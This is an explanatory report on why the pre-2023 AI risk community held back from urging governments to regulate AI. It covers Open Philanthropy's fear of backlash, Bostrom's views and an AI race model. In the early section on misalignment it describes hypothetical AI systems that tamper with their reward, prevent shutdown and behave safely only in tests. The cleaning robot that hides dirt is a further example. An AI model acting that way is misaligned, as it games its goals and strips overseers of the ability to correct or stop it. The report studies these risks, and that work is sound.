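# The AI risk community's caution about engaging governments before 2023

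## Who were the people worried about AI catastrophe, and what did they hold back from doing?

Before 2023, a loose network of researchers, funders and small organisations believed that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might one day cause a global catastrophe. Most came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Others came from the "rationalist" internet forums, whose members study how to reason well. This report calls the whole network the "AI risk community".

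Members of the AI risk community wrote papers and a bestselling book, trained students, made grants and talked to AI companies. They mostly did not campaign for governments to regulate AI or prepare for a disaster, although they thought the stakes were enormous. Many changed course in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The worry

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2015 report, Open Philanthropy's staff thought it plausible that within the century people would build systems able to do most or all human cognitive work. They wrote that this could go badly if someone used the technology as a weapon or a tool of social control, or created a very powerful system whose values conflicted with humanity's interests.

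The first danger is misuse. In a 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky imagined AI speeding up the development of another, extremely powerful technology and an authoritarian government or terrorist group then acquiring it. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was leading Open Philanthropy's work on the subject.

The second danger, misalignment, can arise without anyone intending harm. An AI system is misaligned when it does not reliably do what its operators intend. Karnofsky illustrated the problem using a program that the AI company DeepMind had built to play Atari games. The program received the game score as its "reward" and learned which controls to press to raise it. A far more capable system acting in the real world could technically meet the goal its programmers set by setting its own reward sensor to the maximum,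 then keeping anyone from switching it off. Because the system would need to know a lot about the world to carry out such a plan, it might look safe in every test and fail only after it was in use. In a better-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into paperclips.

The evidence for all this was thin at the time, and people in the field said so. Daniel Dewey (2017) gave the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* while running Open Philanthropy's programme on the subject. He could offer only a picture of a panda that someone had altered to fool an image classifier, and he said it captured just part of the problem. Some of the researchers he had consulted expected alignment to solve itself on the way to useful products, others wanted work on it to start "yesterday", and most fell in between. Karnofsky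 expected AI to do more good than harm and thought the risks did not apply to the systems of 2016. He also doubted that a catastrophic accident was likely, given the precautions he expected people to take. The case for concern rested on a modest probability of an immense loss, which made it awkward to present to ministers.

### Some terms

"Transformative AI" is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave that rough definition (he mentioned the agricultural revolution too) and then a more detailed one. On the detailed version, AI is transformative if it meets any one of these tests:

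- it can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives a change of that size;
- it can perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages;
- it is itself the main driver of such a change, as a very advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weaponry might be.

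"Transformative AI" is a looser term than "artificial general intelligence", a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, or "superintelligence", Bostrom's word for an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain. A system that could design brilliant experiments but do little else might still qualify. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more. Berger and Oehlsen recalled in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that this estimate seemed very bold at the time.

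Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a global scale, including human extinction. Its extreme form is existential risk. A text on AI governance from the Future of Humanity Institute, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines existential risk as the risk of extinction or other destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Longtermism is the view that making the far future go well is among the most important moral tasks of the present. It gives extinction so much weight because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, as well as killing the living one. Longtermism also gave its adherents a reason to be cautious. Dewey pointed out that anyone trying to alter the long-run course of civilisation cannot run several experiments and keep the intervention that worked.

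In a 2020 post, *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer responsible for that area, defined AI governance to include norms, policies, laws, politics and institutions, "not just governments", so long as they affect what AI does to society. A company's rule about when to publish its research would count, so someone could spend a career in AI governance without ever approaching a government.

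### The organisations

The oldest group was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was its best-known figure. Its staff did mathematical research on how to make a smarter-than-human system safe. It raised about $1.2 million in 2014.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with philosophers, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists on its staff. Its early work dealt largely with the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject only after 2009, when, according to Anders Sandberg (2024) in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk grew into *Superintelligence* (2014). The university's Faculty of Philosophy later froze FHI's hiring and fundraising,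 and FHI gives 16 April 2024 as the day it closed.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe set up the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) inside FHI in 2018 to study the politics of advanced AI and advise decision-makers. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), founded in Cambridge in 2012, studies threats that could lead to human extinction, including AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in the Boston area in 2014 under the physicist Max Tegmark, combined research with outreach. It organised conferences and an open letter on AI research, and distributed $10 million from Elon Musk as research grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI, helped to found both CSER and FLI.

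Open Philanthropy was the community's largest funder. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as it announced in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025).

Two other organisations worked mainly on people and expertise. 80,000 Hours, founded in 2011 and named after the approximate number of hours in a working life, publishes career guides, podcasts and job listings, including some on AI policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that opened at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019, provides governments with analysis of AI and great-power competition. Open Philanthropy funded CSET with transformative AI in mind, though CSET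 was never focused on catastrophe in the way FHI was.

The community was small, and its funding was very uneven. FHI ran on about $1 million a year in 2013. Open Philanthropy had committed some $115 million to projects on AI risk by about 2020, according to *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a University of Oxford submission to Britain's national assessment of university research. People moved between the organisations. Dewey had worked at FHI and FLI and had been a research associate of MIRI, and Muehlhauser had been MIRI's executive director. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations about the cause. In a network like this, a view of what was prudent could become the general view without anyone issuing an instruction. But Berger and Oehlsen write that Open Philanthropy funded many people who disagreed about the risks and the remedies.

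### Research, advice, capacity-building and advocacy

The community did four kinds of work that touched on government, and its caution applied mainly to one of them.

In 2017 FHI staff and partners from other institutions held a workshop on how criminals or hostile states might use AI. Their report, published the next year, described the threats to digital, physical and political security and listed open questions.

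Some experts advised officials or legislators who asked for their help. Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in March 2016, and Bostrom to a House of Lords committee on AI in October 2017. Oxford's submission, which the university wrote to prove its influence, cites both appearances. It is good evidence that they took place but weaker evidence of what they changed.

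Capacity-building means paying for people, institutions and networks that could act later, without asking for a particular policy now. Grant-makers usually called it field-building. Sandberg describes the steps as persuading other specialists that a topic deserves study, showing that progress is possible, writing research agendas, setting up organisations, and steering money towards them. A scholarship for a student who may be advising a minister in ten years is one example.

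Advocacy means trying to persuade officials or the public to adopt a stated position. A researcher who tells a committee how an AI system might escape its operators' control is giving advice. The same researcher is engaging in advocacy if they ask to meet the committee's chair and urge a licensing law for large AI projects.

This caution had exceptions. The Center for the Governance of AI reported that it "actively advises governments", which suggests that it did more than respond to requests. Sandberg recalls that FHI's ethos favoured "a form of advocacy" once its researchers had reached an important insight, and that they tried to make the public, policymakers and entrepreneurs aware of it. *Superintelligence*, which described the danger publicly, sold more than 250,000 copies. By 2020 Open Philanthropy also supported some advocacy, on points where its staff felt fairly confident. Muehlhauser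 gave the example of raising awareness of how hard it is to be sure that an advanced AI system will behave as intended.

The community mostly did not ask governments to pass laws, create agencies or negotiate treaties on the grounds that AI might otherwise cause a catastrophe. In 2016, Open Philanthropy thought that regulation at that time would probably do no good and might do harm. Few of the other organisations pressed for it, with FLI the main exception.

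Three fears lay behind this caution. The first was a race, in which governments that saw advanced AI as a source of decisive power might hurry to build it before their rivals and cut safety work to save time. The second was a backlash, in which alarming claims would lead to clumsy rules and turn AI researchers against anyone who raised the subject. The third was lock-in, the chance that a policy or framing of the problem adopted before anyone understood the technology would be very hard to undo.

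### What governments were silent about

Between 2016 and 2022, dozens of governments published official AI strategies. These covered competitiveness (research funding, computing power, attracting companies), jobs and skills, and ethics, which usually meant privacy, bias and transparency. They seldom treated catastrophe as a policy issue. "Governments' silence" refers only to that absence.

Before 2023, governments rarely created a rule, budget or office whose purpose was to make an AI catastrophe less likely. Legislators heard evidence about catastrophe, and a few official documents mentioned it. Governments also addressed AI more generally, as when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

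The community and the strategies differed partly over the scale of AI's effects. Muehlhauser warned that by "transformative" he meant something much larger than other people seemed to mean when they spoke of transformative technologies or a "4th industrial revolution". An official and a grant-maker could agree that AI would transform society even if the official was thinking of productivity growth and the grant-maker was thinking of the future of humanity.

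Why people who believed in the danger did not ask governments to act is a separate question from why governments did not act. The community's restraint is only one possible explanation for government inaction. Muehlhauser mentioned others when he listed the "understandable reasons" why few people working on AI governance shared his focus: the issues were speculative, lay beyond the planning horizon of most institutions, and might be impossible to forecast or do anything about until later. If those were the real obstacles, a determined lobbying campaign in 2018 might have changed very little.

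## Why did Open Philanthropy fear early regulation and backlash?

In a May 2016 post, Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. He argued for doing more, but he also warned about how the work could go wrong, because he thought it "would be easy to do harm while trying to do good". He gave his reasons for keeping away from regulation as part of these warnings.

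### Karnofsky's argument

Raising the profile of AI risk might prompt crude or inaccurate press coverage, and Karnofsky believed it already had to some degree. Such coverage would make governments more likely to regulate prematurely, before anyone understood the technology or its dangers well enough to write helpful rules.

Karnofsky thought early regulation would do damage because the AI systems of 2016 did a lot of good and posed few risks. He expected further progress to bring more accurate medical diagnosis, fewer road accidents and better translation. Regulation could slow this progress. It could also drive research underground or abroad, which would presumably make it harder for a government to monitor dangerous projects later, though Karnofsky did not spell this out.

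Karnofsky also worried about a backlash from AI researchers. He assumed that many of them would oppose regulation and might turn against any talk of risk if they thought it was bringing regulation closer. A funder could provoke this reaction just by appearing to bring regulation closer. That could have done serious harm to Open Philanthropy's plans, since Karnofsky wanted top AI researchers to take leading roles in the safety work.

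Finally, he worried that his own grants would add to the pressure for bad rules, because people paid to think and talk about misuse would have a reason to draw as much attention to it as they could. He did not apply this worry to technical research on accidents, perhaps because computer scientists can show a funder results without press coverage.

Karnofsky called his view of regulation a "current impression", and he still wanted work done on policy. AI risk had received so much attention, some of it exaggerated, that he thought premature intervention was "already a live risk". Since keeping quiet would not remove that risk, he was interested in funding institutions to publish careful analysis of whether and when governments should intervene, even if for the foreseeable future they only argued against it. He also wanted policy experts to consider different ways transformative AI might arrive,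 what governments, companies and researchers should do in each case, and which signs would show that one was becoming more likely. Nearer problems, such as the misuse of drones and surveillance, could be a starting point for this work.

### Bostrom on governments

Bostrom, FHI's director, had taken a similar position a year earlier. In *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising*, a May 2015 interview in The Register, the reporter, paraphrasing Bostrom, wrote that he thought it premature to involve governments in international symposiums or global treaties. Bostrom's own remarks are mostly about where a little extra money or talent would help. He found it hard to see how three more people or another million dollars would make the world noticeably more peaceful. He thought extra money would do more good in research on the control problem (how to keep a very capable AI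 doing what people want) because it had been almost completely ignored.

He did not seem to share Karnofsky's wariness of publicity. He told the reporter that Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were valuable mainly because they drew attention to the subject and could bring in money. But he was careful to say that he was not calling for AI research to stop.

In February 2018 Bostrom spoke at the World Government Summit in Dubai, to an audience that included heads of state. According to Saudi Gazette's *The Future of superintelligence Is far from Clear, says futurist* (2018), he said it was "still too early really for governments to get involved in a big way". The qualification "in a big way" is important, because he also said that governments could already deal with medical data privacy and regulate driverless cars, and that they could help by funding more basic research on superintelligence.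 TradeArabia's *Future of superintelligence far from clear* (2018) has almost the same text, so both outlets probably reprinted one press release and should count as one source. TradeArabia's editors put a line above the quotation about governments trying "to regulate superintelligence", which is more specific than what the quotation says.

Bostrom does not mention a backlash in either the interview or the reports from Dubai. He seems to have reached much the same view of timing as Karnofsky, but because he thought the research was too young to give governments much to act on. He was not avoiding politicians, as he had given evidence to the House of Lords only four months before he went to Dubai.

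### The press and the prospect of regulation

Karnofsky was right that journalists sometimes got the subject wrong. In late April 2016, shortly before his post appeared, Ariel Conn of FLI criticised two articles from the online magazine *Slate* in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (Conn, 2016). In one, Michael Chorost argued that people should let AI evolve, because a machine could not act against humanity until it had feelings, and by then it would have to learn morals to get by among humans. In the other, Adam Elkus criticised Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, based on a single interview. Conn accused Elkus of making up a position for Russell and then attacking it.

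But these articles are poor evidence for the next step in Karnofsky's argument. Chorost was telling readers to worry less, and Elkus thought that Russell had neglected the question of *whose* values a machine should follow. Neither article seems likely to have led a legislator to draft a ban. Conn did think that bad journalism increased fears about AI, but the result she warned of was that a hostile public would make research harder to fund. She also worked for an organisation with a stake in the argument, and she admitted that *Slate* had published a reasonable interview with Russell two days after Elkus's piece. *The Register*'s headline about a "robot uprising" is closer to the sort of coverage Karnofsky had in mind.

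Karnofsky named no bill or agency to show that regulation was close in 2016. The White House was taking an interest in AI, though, and held four symposia on it that summer. One was a public workshop in June on safety and control for AI, which the White House science office co-sponsored with a university, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016). The speakers included an official from the science office and one from DARPA, the American military's research agency. Richard Mallah of FLI spoke at a technical workshop the day before, alongside researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Microsoft and Google.

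Governments often hold meetings like these before they regulate, but many such meetings lead to nothing. Broad rules turned out to be some way off, as the European Commission did not propose its AI Act until 2021.

Another reason to doubt that alarm about superintelligence would produce hasty laws is that the public and political leaders tend to favour near-term problems. Seth Baum, who ran a small think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, made this point in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He compared long-term AI with global warming, which commonly loses out to worries about economic growth. If that is right, officials who read a frightening article about superintelligence were more likely to forget it than to act on it. This suggests that publicity added only a small risk of bad rules, but it doesn't refute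 Karnofsky, who claimed only that publicity would raise the risk.

### How harmful would early rules have been?

Karnofsky's claim that the AI of 2016 posed few risks was open to dispute at the time. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* that year that discrimination was being built into the algorithms behind many "intelligent" systems. One of her examples, according to Baum, was software that courts used to assess criminals, which led to harsher sentences for black Americans than for white ones. Dario Amodei, a researcher who had recently moved from Google to OpenAI, mentioned a Google image classifier that had labelled people of colour as gorillas.

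Karnofsky was looking for dangers on the scale of a global catastrophe, and none of these harms came close. But governments have to deal with smaller harms too. A rule that slowed the adoption of a biased sentencing tool might have been worth having even if it did nothing about transformative AI.

Karnofsky also treated all regulation as alike. A ban on some line of research might well send it abroad. It is much less clear that researchers would emigrate because they had to test a medical program before selling it, or tell the government about a very large project. Karnofsky gave no example of another industry in which early rules had driven research underground, so this part of his argument was a guess. Open Philanthropy later put more emphasis on a general version of the same doubt, that nobody could tell whether a given policy would help or hurt.

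Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, considered when rules can backfire. The paper distinguished between extrinsic measures, which outsiders impose on AI researchers, and intrinsic measures, which get the researchers to want to build beneficial systems. Regulation is extrinsic, whether it is a constraint, such as a ban on a certain design, or an incentive to choose one design over another. Either way, its success can depend on how the people subject to it react.

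Baum gave an example of each outcome. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs generally work, even though the authorities rarely enforce them. But some people believe that if the United States amended its constitution to ban flag burning, more people would burn flags in protest against censorship.

So regulation could plausibly have done more harm than good, as Karnofsky feared. But little research had been done on how to promote beneficial AI, and Baum had to take most of his examples from other fields, such as environmental protection. The flag example is a prediction about an amendment that does not exist, and it cannot show that AI researchers would have responded in the same way.

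Baum wanted governments to design rules with the likely reaction in mind rather than wait. He also wanted reformers to work on the culture of AI research, for example by choosing messengers whom researchers already respected. Karnofsky would probably have agreed about the messengers, because he thought Open Philanthropy needed close ties with leading researchers before it did much else.

### Did publicity turn researchers hostile?

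Some people were already hostile to concerns about advanced AI before Karnofsky wrote. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In December 2015, Russell and Tegmark (2015) felt the need to say that their concern about powerful technologies was "not Luddism, but common sense".

Conn (2016) said in *Transcript* that she had watched all four White House symposia and noticed how often researchers insisted that the talks should stick to short-term issues. When discussing their own work, she added, many of them raised problems of control and transparency that would also matter for advanced systems. In September the AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention.

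Baum linked this hostility to publicity. In his account, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, comments by celebrities and groups like FLI drew a burst of serious attention to long-term AI, which then "sparked backlash" from people who cared about nearer problems. Publicity did annoy some researchers, which is decent evidence for part of what Karnofsky claimed.

AI researchers' hostility apparently had different causes from the one Karnofsky expected, which was opposition to regulation. Ng complained that the future was too uncertain to think about usefully. Crawford said that talk of superintelligence distracted people from discrimination, and she wanted *more* attention on the harm that AI was doing to society. Baum also quoted an older worry, from Nils Nilsson's 2010 history of the field, that AI researchers who worked on human-level machines would "risk losing our respectability". Some of the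 hostility therefore existed four years before *Superintelligence* came out, and it had more to do with scientific caution than with politics.

If researchers disliked the subject because it sounded like science fiction, the AI risk community would not have won them over by avoiding governments, but might have by describing the problem in terms they recognised.

Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried that in June 2016, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Olah (2016) introduced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complaining that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". One of the paper's main examples is a cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing as little dirt as possible, it may learn to close its eyes or shovel the mess into a cupboard. The flaw is the same as in Karnofsky's Atari example, but here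 it does not lead to the end of the world. Amodei, who led the work with Olah, said that people on both sides of the argument had praised the paper.

Amodei had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, although he preferred to focus on systems like those people were already building. So at least one mainstream researcher had read the alarming version of the argument and then went on to do safety work. This is only one case, and he also had other reasons to worry about unreliable systems.

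Over a couple of months, Karnofsky's team at Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI researchers to whom it had no strong ties, and spoke with 25 of them. About three-quarters of the 25 were established academics or senior researchers at companies. The team made a particular effort to find sceptics but met fewer strong ones than it had expected. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks, but they seemed broadly supportive of Open Philanthropy's aims.

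These conversations are weak evidence, and they are biased towards good news. A few well-known researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. The conversations were confidential and often short, and some participants may have been polite because the organisation was about to give away money in their field. Even so, Karnofsky had looked for hostility and found less than he feared, which made him slightly more optimistic about the cause. In the same post, he still warned of a backlash.

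Karnofsky's suspicion about people paid to discuss misuse is harder to check. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a much later letter published on Ng's website DeepLearning.AI, claims that some people began with mild statements about the dangers of AI and became more alarmist as they received attention and praise. That is what Karnofsky predicted, but it is an anecdote from a critic of AI regulation, and from a time when the subject was far more famous. People paid to argue against regulation also need attention, so the same incentive would affect them. A funder can address this by choosing careful people and judging them on their analysis, which is roughly what Karnofsky proposed.

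### A one in ten chance within twenty years

Karnofsky's caution looks odd given his own forecast of at least a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, though he held that figure only with "moderate robustness" and was much surer of 1 per cent. Politics is slow because officials have to learn a subject before they can regulate it sensibly, agencies have to hire people who understand it, and treaties can take many years to negotiate. If his forecast was even roughly right, there was good reason to start at once, because a few clumsy early attempts would do less damage than a late start.

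Karnofsky partly agreed, writing that twenty years was an "urgent" timescale for a philanthropist because philanthropy had often taken a very long time to pay off. But he thought funders should start with field-building, which is slow work. They should support promising groups for years, largely on the strength of their leaders and mission, and help more people become experts on the risks. Those people would remain in the field even if their first projects failed. Open Philanthropy already favoured this approach in immigration and macroeconomic policy. It also suited Karnofsky's uncertainty about timing. He thought transformative AI could quite plausibly be more than a century away, and a law passed early might be out of date before anyone needed it, so training researchers was a safer investment.

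That is a good answer to anyone who thinks he was proposing to do nothing, but it is less convincing about politics. Karnofsky particularly wanted people with strong technical backgrounds, and had in mind fellowships for people with a deep knowledge of AI research. Such people would be very useful to a government that had decided to act, but they would not by themselves give it a reason to act or any experience of regulating AI.

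Baum suggested getting some of that experience through work on near-term AI policy, without a campaign about catastrophe. That would teach legal scholars how the technology worked and create government jobs for AI experts, and both would still be useful when more advanced systems arrived. He thought some laws could last as well, if legislators wrote them in general terms or used them to set up institutions. Such work would have avoided most of the backlash Karnofsky feared, because it would have started from problems that researchers and officials already took seriously. Karnofsky came close to the same idea in his remark about starting from drones and surveillance.

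How much harm the delay could do depended on how much warning there would be. Karnofsky expected that when transformative AI was very close, many people would be intensely aware of the risks and working to reduce them. In that case, a community with plenty of experts but few political allies could find allies later. But he also said that AI might improve quickly and unexpectedly, which would make it harder for society to see the risks coming. Then the experts might be ready but have very little time left to help governments prepare.

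## Why might warning governments have started a race?

Karnofsky feared that governments would handle a warning badly. A government might also take the warning seriously and decide to build the technology itself. To convince a minister that advanced AI could endanger humanity, a researcher has to explain how powerful it might be, for example that it could outperform human scientists or decide a war. A minister who accepts that may conclude that the country needs it first. Bostrom calls this kind of danger an "attention hazard", because drawing attention to a potent idea can lead someone to act on it.

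Competitors who think the winner will take everything have a reason to skip safety work, even if all of them would prefer to be careful.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an FHI technical report with a journal version in 2016, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

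A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much each team minds another one winning. At an enmity of 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, so the lead is just under a third of what the follower could gain by dropping its own.

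At an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, so it is willing to give up nearly all its precautions for a chance of winning. The leader can be sure of staying ahead only if its safety level is no higher than 0.3. At 0.3, it wins, but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.6. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety level below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.3. The follower therefore gains nothing by overtaking, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

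The teams are less hostile in the second case, but no better at safety. This part of the model best supports caution about governments, because states that distrust each other may mind losing much more than companies do. If warnings turned a commercial contest into a national one, enmity could rise and the leader would have less room for precautions.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then drew each team's capability at random from an even spread between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill largely decides the race, and a low one means that a team can gain a lot by taking risks. With a maximum of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

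| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make things worse here mainly because they shrink the leader's advantage. The average gap between the best and second-best teams is a third of the maximum capability with two teams, but only a sixth with five, so a leader that can see its rivals has less of a lead to give up for safety.

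More surprisingly, giving teams more information can encourage them to take risks. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind only modestly improves its chances by cutting corners, and it takes on extra risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway. Weak teams have a reason to cut corners once they know their own capabilities, and a leader with a close rival also has one once teams know each other's.

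There are exceptions. When enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, as the 42 and 56 per cent in the table show. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, since a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

A government that entered the race would add a team, and its intelligence service might tell it how close its rivals were. But it could also merge the projects in its own country. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

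### What the model leaves out

In the model, every team is already racing, so it can't show that a warning would start a race. Anyone who uses it to argue for keeping quiet must also assume that a warned government would compete rather than regulate.

In the thread *AI arms race* on LessWrong, a rationalist forum, a reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. In the worked example, with enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, suppose a regulator can hold both teams to a safety level of at least 0.5. The follower can no longer drop below 0.5, so the leader can choose 0.8 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls from 70 to 20 per cent. This works if both teams are companies in one country, but rival states would need a treaty, which is harder to get and to enforce.

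Armstrong and colleagues listed other simplifications. Real teams would have only a rough idea of each other's capabilities and might dislike some rivals more than others. The model also goes straight to the Nash equilibrium, the point where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, while real teams would get there gradually, if at all. In an unpublished paper, *AI races*, Toby Ord apparently used a different simple model to argue that companies were unlikely to end up with very low safety, because all of them would do better under other arrangements, such as an enforceable agreement to publish safety research.

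The FHI researchers recommended building trust "between nations and groups", setting up joint projects, and reaching agreements that would let teams take more care than if each acted alone. They also thought models like theirs might help in regulating AI. They did not conclude that people should avoid governments, and it would be hard to do much of what they recommended without telling governments why it was needed.

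### Openness and rivalry between states

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) thought that the short-term effects of greater openness among AI developers would mostly be good. He was less sure about the period around the arrival of advanced AI, because sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities might narrow the gap between competitors. A team would then be more likely to have to give up every safety method that caused delay or limited performance in order to win. Openness about safety measures and goals seemed good to him in both the short and the long run.

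Bostrom was writing about developers, but the distinction is also useful for warnings. A researcher can explain to officials how to test a system for dangerous behaviour without telling them who is likely to build the most powerful one, or when. But officials will want to know why the tests matter, and the researcher would then have to explain that the system might be extremely powerful.

Dafoe, then teaching at Yale and a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, applied the race argument to countries in a 2017 talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston. He conjectured that alignment might not be very hard if developers had enough time to test the finished system, as drug companies test a medicine, but might be almost impossible if they didn't. A race would leave developers less time, so if he was right, preventing one would be among the main problems for people working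 on AI strategy.

Dafoe thought national governments made this problem harder. He quoted DeepMind's chief executive making the same point, and told the audience that the race was between countries as well as between American companies. He also saw signs of "AI nationalism". Countries without a Google or an Amazon wanted their own national champions, and China was already trying to build them.

Dafoe did not advise his audience to avoid governments. He expected governments to become more involved at some point and wanted people to prepare for it, including through "policy engagement". He thought it "politically infeasible" to stop AI progress, a view that some in the AI risk community openly challenged in 2022. He also expected many people in government to dismiss the whole subject. Officials who dismiss superintelligence will not start a crash programme to build it, so on his account the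 danger lay mostly in the minority who might believe the warning.

The community asked developers to avoid a race. Conn (2017) discussed the "Race Avoidance" principle in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* Under this principle, teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards.

### The harm in talking about a race

Talk of an AI race might do damage even before a race exists. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of this talk as well as those of an actual race. Both worked at Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh at CSER. They thought such competition could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to describe AI development in ways that would encourage cooperation. The paper shared the best-paper prize at a new conference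 on AI, ethics and society, so the argument had an audience outside the AI risk community.

They did not claim that the race was only talk. Companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and states had announced ambitious plans. In *AGI*, a set of slides for a talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) distinguished several contests that people tended to lump together, including those over talent, business and military uses. A country can be well ahead in one and behind in another.

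The idea of a race can harm governance by giving companies an argument against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg made an early version of this argument without invoking superintelligence. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Facebook founder told the US Senate in 2018 that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors.

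Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper is more useful for deciding how to talk to governments than whether to talk to them. A researcher could tell officials that AI systems might escape human control without mentioning China, but couldn't control what the officials said to each other afterwards.

### Szilárd and Ellsberg

The best-known historical argument is Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), which describes two occasions when American experts urged their government to win a race that the other side was not running.

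The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939, fearing that German scientists would build a bomb for Hitler, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American effort. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. The following June, Hitler decided against one. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans carried on, spending 0.4 per cent of US GDP on the Manhattan Project in its most expensive year. Belfield thought it plausible that the scientists had brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade.

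Belfield's other case is the "missile gap". Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND, an American defence think tank, in the late 1950s, when the air force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, while the United States had about forty. By then the fear of falling behind had sped up the American build-up, perhaps by around five years.

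RAND reminded Belfield of the AI risk community. RAND's analysts worked very long hours and believed they knew more about the danger than the generals or the president did. Ellsberg and a colleague turned down a generous pension because they did not expect to live long enough to collect it. Belfield worried that people who had spent years warning against AI races might one day call for an American "sprint" out of fear of a Chinese one.

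The Szilárd story fits the worry about starting a race, but it is a weaker reason for not telling governments about catastrophic risk. Szilárd warned Roosevelt that an enemy might get a bomb, not that a bomb might escape its makers' control, so the obvious response was to build one first. Someone who warns a government about misaligned AI is telling it that its own project could cause a disaster, which is a reason to slow down.

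A reader commenting on Belfield's essay mentioned a closer parallel. The reader wrote that Japan supposedly began its biological weapons programme because Westerners were writing about the dangers of germ warfare and the need to ban it, and the Japanese assumed that Western countries must have programmes of their own. In this account, the warnings were about the technology itself, and they still encouraged what they were meant to prevent. But this was a passing remark, and a single case would not show how often such warnings backfire.

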